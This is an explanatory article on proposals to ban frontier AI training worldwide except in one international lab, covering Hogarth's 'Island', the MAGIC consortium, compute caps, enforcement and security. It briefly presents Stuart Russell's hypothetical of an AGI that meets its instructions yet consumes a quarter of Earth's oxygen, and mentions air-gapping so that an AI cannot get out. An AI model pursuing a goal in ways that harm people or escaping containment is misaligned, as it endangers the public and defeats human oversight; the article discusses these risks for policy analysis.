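# A global moratorium on frontier AI training with one permitted international lab

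## What does it mean to stop frontier AI training everywhere except in one lab?

Under the proposed global moratorium on frontier AI training, governments would forbid every company, university and state agency to train AI systems above a certain size, except for a single laboratory that the governments run jointly. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as the large models behind chatbots. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or flag fraudulent payments, would not be affected.

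The idea took shape in 2023. In April, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth described a plan under which the most powerful AI could legally be built only in a sealed facility he called the "Island". In October, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international body with the sole right to develop advanced AI. No government has adopted either plan.

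Both respond to the fear that developers will build a system more capable than people before anyone knows how to make it do what people want. Researchers call that unsolved task the alignment problem. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, and expert opinion varies widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents thought that if AI came to outperform humans at every task, the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, would be at least 10%.

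### What the ban would count

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs at human level across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. OpenAI, in a charter quoted by Hausenloy and colleagues, defined it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Scher and colleagues require human-level performance in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI that substantially exceeds humans at most or all intellectual tasks. Some writers use the two terms interchangeably.

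A treaty could hardly forbid something whose definition is in dispute. Worse, nobody can tell before a training run how capable the resulting system will be. So the proposals instead forbid training runs that use more than a set amount of computation.

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers run data through the network, measure how far its output falls from what they wanted, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for the whole run is the model's training compute. FLOP here measures work done, not the speed of a computer. A compute cap is a legal ban on training runs that use more than a set number of FLOP, and the permitted lab is the one organisation that may exceed it.

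Several proposals set the training cap at 10^24 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest this figure, and Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, recommends it as roughly the size of ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues chose the same cap two years later, when it was a stricter limit. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can download those two models, but under the cap only the permitted lab could train another model with that much compute.

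A ban of this kind is at least conceivable because a developer who wants to pass the threshold of 10^24 operations in reasonable time must buy or rent a great deal of expensive hardware. A single chip that sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half the rated speed of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip, would need about 63 years to perform that many. A thousand of them would need about 23 days and would cost around $31 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give (about $500,000 for sixteen).

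Hardware of that sort leaves traces. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare compute with the other ingredients of AI and find it much the easiest to govern:

- It is detectable. Frontier training occupies thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of electricity. The Microsoft site of the type that trained GPT-4 probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts, and by one estimate only about 140 data centres of that class existed in 2023.
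- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot run the same computing power at the same time. An algorithm, once published, is out for good. The United States government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. They have no such measure for the talent of researchers, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely a state may watch them.
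- Its supply chain is narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

A moratorium would regulate AI at training, rather than at the point of sale or use as with most products, partly because copies of a finished model are hard to find. Running a copy takes far less compute than training the model. Someone can also steal or leak the weights, and then they can't be recalled. Hausenloy and colleagues add that a system might acquire dangerous abilities during training, in which case testing the finished model would be too late.

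Compute is still only a proxy for the capabilities people worry about. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised systems could be dangerous even with very little compute. Another option is to try to limit capability directly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported in November that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI labs to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each increase. Outsiders can check a limit on capability only if it is defined in measurable terms, and the 2023 proposals used FLOP because FLOP could already be counted.

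### The two institutions behind the idea

CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that many states share. European governments founded it through a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which came into force in September 1954. Under Article II, CERN does no military work and must make its results generally available. Each member state has one vote on its council. Chatham House, a policy institute, says that pooling money and expertise made possible science on a scale that no single country could have reached. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build CERN's best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider, over a decade.

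CERN has no monopoly on physics research. Article II of its convention requires it to cooperate with laboratories in its member states and avoid duplicating their research, which assumes that those laboratories keep operating. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for exclusive control because it governs access to facilities of unmatched size. But those facilities are exclusive because they are expensive. A government with enough money may legally build a rival collider, whereas the MAGIC plan would make a rival AI lab illegal.

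The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. It doesn't build bombs or power reactors, though for reactors this is more by practice than by law, since its 1956 statute lets it acquire facilities that its functions require.

Where the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) apply, its statute gives inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people they need to account for nuclear material. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes it to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off assistance, ask for its materials back and suspend a member's privileges.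 Its safeguards also depend on consent, since they cover the agency's own projects and whatever else states ask it to cover. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually mean an inspectorate like this, which would set standards and check developers but train no frontier models.

A moratorium with one permitted lab needs a shared facility and multinational staff like CERN's. It also needs inspectors like the IAEA's, because an unchecked cap would restrain only those who would have complied anyway. Neither institution is a precedent for the lab's monopoly, since states under IAEA safeguards run their own reactors and CERN's members run their own physics laboratories. CERN must share its findings, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues want the lab's research vetted before it leaves the building, even for scientists from member countries.

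The phrase "CERN for AI" tends to obscure these distinctions. Miotti uses it for MAGIC, including its monopoly, but most people who use it don't have a ban in mind. The GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, calls the proposals under that name ambiguous because they range from pooled training of frontier models to basic safety research, and from one central site to just a funding scheme.

### Cap or no cap, lab or no lab

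Two yes-or-no questions sort the proposals better than the labels do. Would the plan forbid large training runs? Would it create a joint laboratory?

| | Joint lab | No joint lab |
|---|---|---|
| **Cap on training compute** | MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues: nobody but the joint lab may train above the threshold | The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues: nobody at all may train above the threshold |
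| **No cap** | The "CERN for AI" that Chatham House examines: a public safety-research body alongside the companies | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023: a company's voluntary rules for its own models |

Without a cap on training elsewhere, a joint lab has to compete with other developers. Chatham House expects that such a lab would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on commercial labs for information about them. Researchers might then prefer to work for the companies. The MAGIC plan removes this disadvantage by capping everyone else below the level at which the joint lab may work.

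Supporters of a cap without a permitted lab have no such exception to defend, but the cap leaves open what happens next. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, want the halt to last for decades if necessary. They list a globally monitored AI development project among the possible conditions for ending it. The proposals in the top two cells of the table therefore differ less than they appear to, and part of the disagreement is about timing.

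The remaining cell, with neither a cap nor a lab, is closest to how the industry operated when the proposals appeared. A company with a responsible scaling policy tests its models for dangerous capabilities as it builds larger ones and decides for itself how to respond to the results. Miotti objects that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because development continues until a test shows that a model is dangerous.

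### The argument for combining them

Stripped down, the case for a cap with one exempt lab runs as follows.

1. Developers who race one another cut back on safety. (Disputed in degree.)
2. A worldwide ban on the largest training runs ends the race. (Disputed.)
3. A ban without exceptions gives up the benefits of advanced AI, along with research that might make it safe. (Disputed.)
4. Therefore one laboratory, under international supervision, should continue. (Disputed.)

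The claim about racing rests on an economic argument. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safe designs to carry a "safety tax", a loss of capability or speed that a developer accepts in exchange for control. Connecting a system to the internet and giving it more compute makes it more useful and easier to sell, so in a competitive market the less cautious product wins. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, also thinks competition could make safety harder to prioritise. Neither the economic argument nor Coxon's testimony shows how much racing reduces safety. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that they lack substantial empirical evidence for the safer designs that competition supposedly drives out.

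It is much less certain that a ban would end the race. Miotti states flatly that a global compute cap would end the corporate race. The cap's global scope matters. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also worry that states that join a treaty might run secret projects and that states outside it might openly defy the ban.

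A fixed cap on training compute would become less effective over time even if everyone obeyed it, because methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that held, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. Their draft would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100-class chips outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed earlier, sixteen chips would need about four years to perform 10^24 FLOP, but only about two weeks to perform 10^22. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the threshold over time. Scher and colleagues think that is not enough and would also restrict research into better algorithms, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

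The MAGIC plan aims for its lab to produce medical and scientific discoveries first, and later general systems that could do a large share of paid work. A ban without exceptions would forgo these possible benefits. The plan also calls for researchers to experiment on models of existing size until they can build safe ones, and only then to move to larger models. Scher and colleagues agree that a halt forgoes beneficial capabilities, but think the loss is worth bearing. They would reduce it by leaving current AI in use and exempting specialised applications such as self-driving cars. They expect alignment research to mature during the halt, which suggests they think much of the necessary research can be done without new frontier models. A good deal of the case for the lab depends on whether that is true.

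The three preceding claims are not enough to support the conclusion. A joint lab would avoid commercial pressure, but it would still have to train systems that nobody yet knows how to align. Scher and colleagues reject a joint development project for now for this reason, noting that regulators and international bodies do not know how to align them either. The argument also does not establish that there should be only one lab. That requires a further claim, either that a second lab would restart the race or that each extra site would multiply the chance of theft and accidents. Hausenloy and colleagues are flexible on the number. They grant that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one, and they allow for a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, although this would somewhat weaken security and control.

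## Where did the idea come from?

The lab and the ban have separate origins. Gary Marcus, a New York University psychology professor who had founded an AI company, called for an international AI laboratory in 2017 because he thought the field was progressing too slowly. The people who called for a halt in March 2023 thought it was moving too fast. Hogarth combined the two ideas a few weeks later.

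### A laboratory to speed AI up

According to the GCSP, Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in 2017. TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) reports that he told the summit researchers were much further from "strong" AI, roughly what people now call AGI, than many believed. He argued for the idea more fully that summer in a New York Times article, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat also carried.

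Marcus thought that neither university nor corporate labs could teach a machine to understand what it reads. University labs were too small, because a reading machine would have to parse sentences, connect them with other knowledge and draw inferences, and any one of those problems could occupy a lab for a lifetime. Companies such as Google and Facebook had the money, but pressure to deliver quarterly results kept them on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He envied the physicists at CERN, who had thousands of colleagues and billions of dollars, worked on tightly defined projects and shared what they found. OpenAI, which had about 50 staff at the time, seemed tiny to him by comparison.

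He did not ask for a ban. He wrote that there was nothing wrong with the companies' research, only that it was unlikely to produce major breakthroughs. His international lab would have worked alongside them and made its results a public good. Companies later made many of the advances in machine reading that he had thought them badly placed to make, using deep learning, the method he considered insufficient. By 2023 few people could justify a joint lab by saying that industry was too slow.

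### A pause with no laboratory

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If developers did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

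The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that outsiders would audit and that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also asked for new regulators, public money for safety research and official tracking of large pools of computing power. They did not propose a joint laboratory, and the same companies would have resumed training after the pause under stricter rules.

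The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) outlined the compute cap. In response to the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, it said that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It did not suggest a number. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter gave no method of verification.

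The institute's staff also answered the worry that other countries would catch up during the pause, saying that six months was too short for that. This is a reasonable defence of a six-month pause, but it weakens as the pause gets longer, and a ban that lasts for years has to bind the other countries too.

In the event no one paused, as MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) reported that September.

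Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of superhuman AI for about twenty years, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would cap the computing power that anyone could use for training and lower the cap as methods improved. They would track sales of the chips used for training and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

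Yudkowsky allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries. If the policy began in the United States, he argued, China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. He considered exempting only systems trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, and he would have dropped that exemption if it complicated matters at all. He did not discuss an international lab. But he expected a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone no matter who built it, and thought that learning to build one safely could take thirty years or more, so his argument leaves no obvious room for a lab that would start sooner. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

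### The Island

Hogarth's essay, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", appeared in the Financial Times on 13 April 2023. He invested in AI start-ups and co-wrote the annual *State of AI Report*. In the essay, he recalled a machine-learning researcher telling him that AGI was possible "from now onwards". Al-Sibai highlighted this remark in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, her report on the essay.

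Hogarth thought the abbreviation AGI was too bland for what it stood for, so he used "God-like AI" instead. He defined this as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it (quoted in full in Omaar, 2023). That describes superintelligence rather than AGI in the usual sense. He was clear that nobody had built one yet.

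He illustrated how an AGI might do harm with an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Longreads reproduces the example, in which the United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic. Knowing that careless instructions are dangerous, the UN specifies that the by-products must be non-toxic and must not harm fish. The AGI devises a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nobody in the story is malicious or even especially careless. If that is the danger, vetting the people who use an AGI would not be enough, which is an argument for controlling where anyone builds one.

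Hogarth offered the Island as a thought experiment about regulating AI under two separate regimes. On the Island, experts would try to build God-like AI in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Trying to build it anywhere else would be illegal. A system could leave the Island for commercial use only if it were provably safe. Other AI work would not be subject to these rules.

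He admitted that this might sound like *Jurassic Park*, but cited CERN as a real precedent. He argued that governments had already taken the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research by giving it to an intergovernmental organisation, and that CERN had operated that way for almost 70 years.

CERN shows that states can run a demanding scientific programme together for decades without a commercial owner. It is much weaker evidence that they could take one away from private companies, because particle physics was not a profitable industry in 1954 and CERN's founders had no firms to shut down or absorb. CERN also never had a monopoly. A closer precedent for the proposed lab's monopoly is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear activities, which governments never put into effect.

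Near the end of the essay, Hogarth disclosed that he held a small stake in Anthropic. He said the company had invested heavily in alignment but was caught in the same race as its rivals, so he would support strong regulation and a plan to turn such companies into a CERN-like organisation. If the Island were created this way, its staff and equipment would come largely from the companies that the ban closed down.

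A newspaper essay can't be a treaty, and Hogarth left most of the institutional questions open:

- **Threshold.** He would have outlawed attempts to build God-like AI, but he gave no amount of compute and no test of capability by which a court could recognise an attempt. A company could describe the same training run as work on a better chatbot.
- **Membership.** He said that labs and nations would need to coordinate to an extraordinary degree. He did not say which states would have to join, or how they would make decisions.
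- **Enforcement.** He urged governments to regulate access to the newest AI hardware, and thought they had until the end of 2023 to take control in this way. He proposed no inspectors or penalties, and no response to a state that refused to take part.
- **Ownership.** Someone would be able to sell systems that left the Island, but he did not say who would own them or keep the revenue. If the staff or the member states stood to profit from an early release, the motive he wanted to remove would be back.
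- **Proof.** Nobody in 2023 knew how to prove that a large neural network was safe. Hogarth did not say what would count as proof or who would judge it, and a strict judge might never let anything out.

The last of these affects what kind of proposal the Island is. If the standard of proof is loose, the Island is a way to develop powerful AI in a secure lab and then sell it. A strict standard brings it close to Yudkowsky's indefinite ban, except that researchers there would keep building the kind of AI he feared.

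### Early objections

One early response came from an anonymous blogger, whose post *Why Creating an ‘Island’ for God-Like AI Might Not Be the Best* (2023) carries little authority but discusses the Island directly. The blogger's first objection was that nobody yet understood the risks of AGI, and that if they turned out to be small, the Island would be a burdensome and unnecessary precaution. Hogarth had been similarly uncertain about the risks but concluded that developers should slow down. The blogger was right that caution has drawbacks, but judging whether they are justified requires an estimate of the risk, which neither writer had.

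The blogger also argued that developers could not build AGI in isolation, because they would need talented people, advanced hardware and large datasets from the rest of society. Developers would need all of these, but an air gap doesn't keep them out. It exists to stop the AI from getting out, and staff can still carry chips and data into a sealed building.

Isolation also makes it harder for the staff to decide whether a system is safe to release. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that current models are unpredictable, and quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that developers must deploy a model to a million people before they discover some of the things it can do. This unpredictability also makes Hogarth's exit condition hard to meet by testing alone, since some of the evidence about a system would appear only after its release. The alternative is to design systems whose limits engineers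 can establish in advance, which was an unsolved problem.

The blogger's third complaint was that Hogarth, in proposing the Island, assumed only AGI developers understood the danger; the blogger preferred regulation drawn up with AI safety experts. The complaint misreads Hogarth. He wanted governments to hold hearings where independent experts would cross-examine the labs, and his sketch did not exclude such experts from the Island.

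Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, criticised Hogarth's description of AI as "God-like". In a statement to a United States Senate forum in December 2023, she argued that the term polarises the debate and conveys a story rather than facts. She reminded senators that people had once feared that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a black hole and destroy the Earth, and that a 2001 physics paper had described such colliders as potential "black hole factories". The collider belongs to CERN, the institution Hogarth used as his model. It went into operation and no disaster followed.

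The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because AI developers have no natural record like the one physicists could cite. Cosmic rays had been striking the Earth for billions of years at higher energies than the collider could reach. Omaar herself granted that policymakers could not tell which AI experts were right and would have to contend with the risk.

She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define AGI, build tests for it and decide in advance whom to notify if one appeared. She did not discuss the Island, and her institute would not restrict anyone. But if it succeeded, it would fill the most obvious gap in Hogarth's ban by providing a way to tell when someone had broken it.

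### OpenAI's two options

On 22 May 2023, less than six weeks after Hogarth's essay, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They said the leading developers would need to coordinate to keep this safe, and suggested two ways to do so. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grew each year, with an international organisation to back the agreement.

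The government project resembles the Island but would not have a monopoly. Altman and his colleagues wrote of "many" current efforts joining it and did not propose outlawing the rest. They separately called for an agency like the IAEA to inspect any effort above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute, which suggests that they expected several efforts to continue. They wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to work without licences or audits. Hogarth had also divided AI into two regimes, but he would have barred everyone outside the Island from the upper one, whereas OpenAI would have allowed in anyone who passed inspection.

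A limit on growth differs from a fixed cap. If governments let training compute double each year, the largest permitted run would be 32 times bigger after five years, while under a fixed cap it would stay the same size. OpenAI had earlier suggested that the most advanced developers might agree to limit the growth of compute, and the pause letter had quoted that suggestion. In May the company spoke of limiting capability instead, an idea that Altman and Brockman took up again in 2026.

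The three also explained why they did not propose stopping work on superintelligence. They wrote that the possible benefits were enormous, that the cost of building it fell every year and that the number of developers was growing quickly. They said that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even that might fail.

OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the company's own plan for an inspectorate, which it hoped to make workable by tracking compute and energy use. An agency that can find every large training project to audit could also find the projects it needed to stop. A ban would be harder to enforce because developers would have more reason to hide, but an inspectorate would also have to find developers who do not want to be found.

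### Hogarth in government

In June 2023 the British government appointed Hogarth to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, a new body with £100 million to spend on large general-purpose AI models. Some advocates of a cap saw this as an opportunity. In July, Miotti published a set of priorities for the taskforce. According to Hausenloy and colleagues, these included a compute threshold above which governments would supervise training runs and a higher one above which they would prohibit them.

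The taskforce instead recruited researchers to examine the models that companies were building. In November 2023 the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, and kept Hogarth as chair. The institute's job was to test advanced models, research safety, and share information with other governments and the public. It was not a regulator and had no power to forbid a training run, and it did not set out to build a frontier model of its own.

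Neither body moved towards an Island. One likely reason is that most of the leading developers were American, so a British law against training God-like AI would not have applied to them. Without a treaty, a British Island would have been one more competitor.

The institute's testing was still arguably groundwork for Hogarth's proposal, because nobody could apply his exit condition without a science of AI evaluation. But Hogarth had asked for proof of safety, and a test can reveal that one model is dangerous without being able to prove that another is safe. The institute also examined models that companies had already trained or were about to release, whereas the Island was meant to control who could train them.

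People outside government developed the thought experiment into a proposal for an institution. In an October 2023 paper on MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues cited Hogarth's essay and listed him, by then chair of the taskforce, among the public figures calling for international bodies to govern AI. They also listed António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Altman, whose company had proposed an inspectorate but not a monopoly. Miotti and Akash Wasil also borrowed some of Hogarth's language in *Taking control*, published the same month. They wrote that a global compute cap would let the lab do its research without getting locked into a "race to godlike AI".

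## How would the Multinational AGI Consortium work?

The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would have four properties. It would be exclusive, meaning nobody else could legally develop advanced AI. It would put safety ahead of speed, guard its models and methods about as closely as a weapons laboratory does, and share its benefits among member states. They describe a mechanism for each property and acknowledge where it might fail.

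The MAGIC paper states at its start and end that it does not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws it would take to enforce one. It presents MAGIC as one possible future, not the only solution, and describes an institution that already has its members and legal powers, with only a brief sketch of how it would get them. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil fill some of the gap with a timetable, stricter rules for companies and an emergency procedure.

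### The public version

Miotti published a simpler version of the plan in TIME, in the run-up to Britain's AI summit of November 2023. His article, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, began with the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and credited CERN and the IAEA with helping humanity survive what followed. He called the proposed body the "Multilateral" AGI Consortium and asked the United States and Britain to get it started after the summit.

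Miotti compared his design to the way governments regulate biological research. They either ban the engineering of lethal pathogens or confine it to laboratories with very strict biological safety, while most drug research goes ahead under agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration. He wanted a similar division for AI, with one secure lab for the dangerous work. He also likened computing power to uranium, the main resource for nuclear weapons, which governments already control internationally.

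The pathogen comparison supports using secure labs, but not restricting the work to one lab, since dozens of sites around the world work at the highest biosafety level. Miotti also wrote of a "growing consensus" for an international institution and mentioned Joe Biden, Rishi Sunak and António Guterres, but named no leader who backed a monopoly.

The opinion polls that Miotti and Wasil cite in *Taking control* also fail to show that the public wants MAGIC. In a British poll that their own campaign group, Control AI, commissioned, 78% supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI, and 74% thought the government should prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". A watchdog would inspect AI developers, whereas MAGIC would develop AI itself. The second answer supports a ban on superhuman AI, but MAGIC could build such systems once it could show they were safe, so those respondents may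 not have wanted MAGIC either.

### Enforcing the monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues give most of the work of detecting forbidden training runs to cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. The ban would take shape in the following order.

1. The United States and a few other countries, which between them oversee most advanced AI development, forbid training runs above the threshold on their own territory.
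2. They require cloud providers to block any run that would exceed it. Almost all AI companies work with such a provider.
3. These national bans become the basis of a treaty, which creates MAGIC. Members check one another's enforcement, perhaps by inspecting data centres in person or by testing finished models.
4. Members set up a directory of AI chips. In 2023 most commercial buyers could get an H100 without anyone tracking where it went.
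5. Members refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stay out of the treaty or break it.

Hausenloy and colleagues think that the second step would need no new monitoring within each country, because cloud providers already track the size of training runs for ordinary business reasons. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10^24 FLOP takes about 556,000 chip-hours, which a provider would almost certainly record in order to bill the customer. But billing records don't show what the hours were used for, and a company with a popular chatbot also uses a great many of them to answer its customers. Someone who wanted to hide a training run could also spread it over several accounts. And Google both rents out computing power and trains frontier models, so it would be policing its own compliance with the limit.

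The chip directory and export controls are meant to keep the ban working in the long run. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher, that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. They expect the number to grow as investment rises and chips become cheaper.

Many more organisations could reach the threshold, which is well below the state of the art. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, its later notes on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. A university could afford that, so the inspectors would have to watch far more than thirty organisations.

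Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the monopoly would weaken if compute became a poorer guide to capability.

### The order of research

MAGIC's mandate would be to build advanced AI as safely as possible, even if that took much longer. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as the largest then in existence (the paper's example is GPT-4) and rework them until they could interpret the models' computations and set bounds on their capabilities. The first target would be a provably safe system that matches existing models. The lab would expand its models' capabilities only after reaching that target, and then slowly. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

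That last rule shows how the cap is supposed to help the lab. A company that stopped for two years would lose its customers to a rival, but MAGIC could wait because it would have no legal rivals.

The paper names a few designs that might be safer. Cognitive emulation tries to build systems with predictable limits by imitating human-like reasoning. The open agency model keeps a system's picture of the world separate from the parts that plan and act. Hausenloy and colleagues also point out in a footnote that humans are human-level systems and do not inevitably cause human extinction. This shows only that such a system can exist, and engineers cannot copy a brain. According to the paper, all of these designs would carry the safety tax, since none could compete with a conventional model that used more compute.

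Safety research of this kind can also be dangerous. One way to make a model easier to understand is to get the same abilities out of a smaller network. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Suppose MAGIC learned to match it with a fiftieth of the compute, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone who got hold of the method could then train a model like GPT-4 while staying below the cap. Applying the method to the largest existing models might produce something much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting the lab's findings because of this danger.

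Hausenloy and colleagues expect the lab's first products to be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They hope for results such as cures for cancer. The lab would check that each output posed no safety risk before releasing it.

The lab would start with general models for its safety research and narrow ones for its early output. The paper does not explain how the lab would divide its staff and computers between them. A bigger problem is that narrow tools do not need a monopoly. A private company built AlphaFold, and the moratorium would leave such work legal for everyone. Member states could pay for the early benefits of MAGIC without banning anything. Only the monopoly could provide the later, general-purpose systems, but these depend on a proof of safety that nobody knew how to give.

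### Security and the staff

Governments and criminals would badly want to steal MAGIC's models. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose air-gapping its sensitive computers from the internet and using specialised encrypted hardware. Guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the site, which would be in a neutral, stable country. They suggest Singapore because it has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China.

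Staff would face severe restrictions. Scientists would work in separate compartments so that no one person knew everything. They would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", which at nuclear facilities, according to the paper, covers finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. They would also sign non-disclosure agreements enforceable by prison, and non-compete clauses that stopped them from doing similar work after they left. The non-compete clauses would matter mainly for scientists with offers from countries that had not joined the treaty, since no other employer inside the treaty area could legally do that work. A court in Singapore might find it hard to enforce the clauses in those countries.

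Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrets can last, since the US military kept it secret from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The public knew nothing until Hiroshima, but the example is a poor one because the Soviet Union had informants inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos and passed on details of the bomb's design. MAGIC would most need to keep out rival states, and a multinational staff would give them more ways to infiltrate it.

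Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety research would probably slow it down. They do not settle whether the labs in their fallback network of fewer than ten would share models or only findings. If every lab held a copy of the best model, a thief could target the least secure of up to nine sites. If each lab kept its models to itself, the labs could not easily check one another's safety claims.

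The proposal also says that researchers need not move to a single site, since much of the work can be done remotely, and a footnote suggests a "compute bank" that would let outsiders use the lab's computing power remotely. Neither fits easily with an air gap. The lab could run a connected system for ordinary research and an isolated one for dangerous models, but someone would have to decide before each experiment which system to use.

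### Members and benefits

The treaty would need powerful sponsors, and Hausenloy and colleagues have in mind the United States and China, along with an initial coalition of other states. They want an early and credible promise that every other country may join. Most countries have no frontier developers and little influence over those that exist, so membership would give them a say in frontier development and a share of the proceeds.

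Some benefits would be easier to share than others. A scientific discovery costs almost nothing to pass on, so MAGIC could give it to every member at once. Income would be harder to share. Hausenloy and colleagues say that members would have to distribute the gains from general-purpose systems equitably, but they offer no formula. Dividing the income by population would favour India and China, while dividing it by contributions to the budget would favour the rich countries that paid for the lab.

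The MAGIC proposal cites as a precedent the TRIPS agreement, a trade treaty on intellectual property, and credits it with giving developing countries access to medicines. That reading is generous, because TRIPS requires members of the World Trade Organization to protect patents, including drug patents, and developing countries had to fight for clear permission to use its exceptions. Their experience suggests that poorer countries should get their terms in writing before joining MAGIC.

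The Montreal Protocol, another precedent cited for MAGIC, is a better guide to how governments can phase out a technology. Governments agreed to stop producing CFCs, which were damaging the ozone layer, and industry moved to less harmful substitutes. Manufacturers could make those substitutes, but MAGIC would still have to invent a safe substitute for advanced AI.

Hausenloy and colleagues also admit that open membership conflicts with security. They propose letting many countries join the moratorium but only a few people work on the most sensitive research. The lab would select scientists for their expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and try to represent as many countries as it could. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that states left out of the research would still have reason to join, because they would get economic benefits and a safer world. Those states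 would have to trust the lab's own account of what it was building.

### Two thresholds

The two-threshold scheme is older than MAGIC. It comes from *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, a set of proposals to Hogarth's taskforce published in July 2023 by Conjecture, the AI start-up that employed Miotti. The document calls the lower limit the "Frontier Threshold" and the higher one the "Horizon Threshold". Hausenloy and colleagues repeat the scheme in a footnote.

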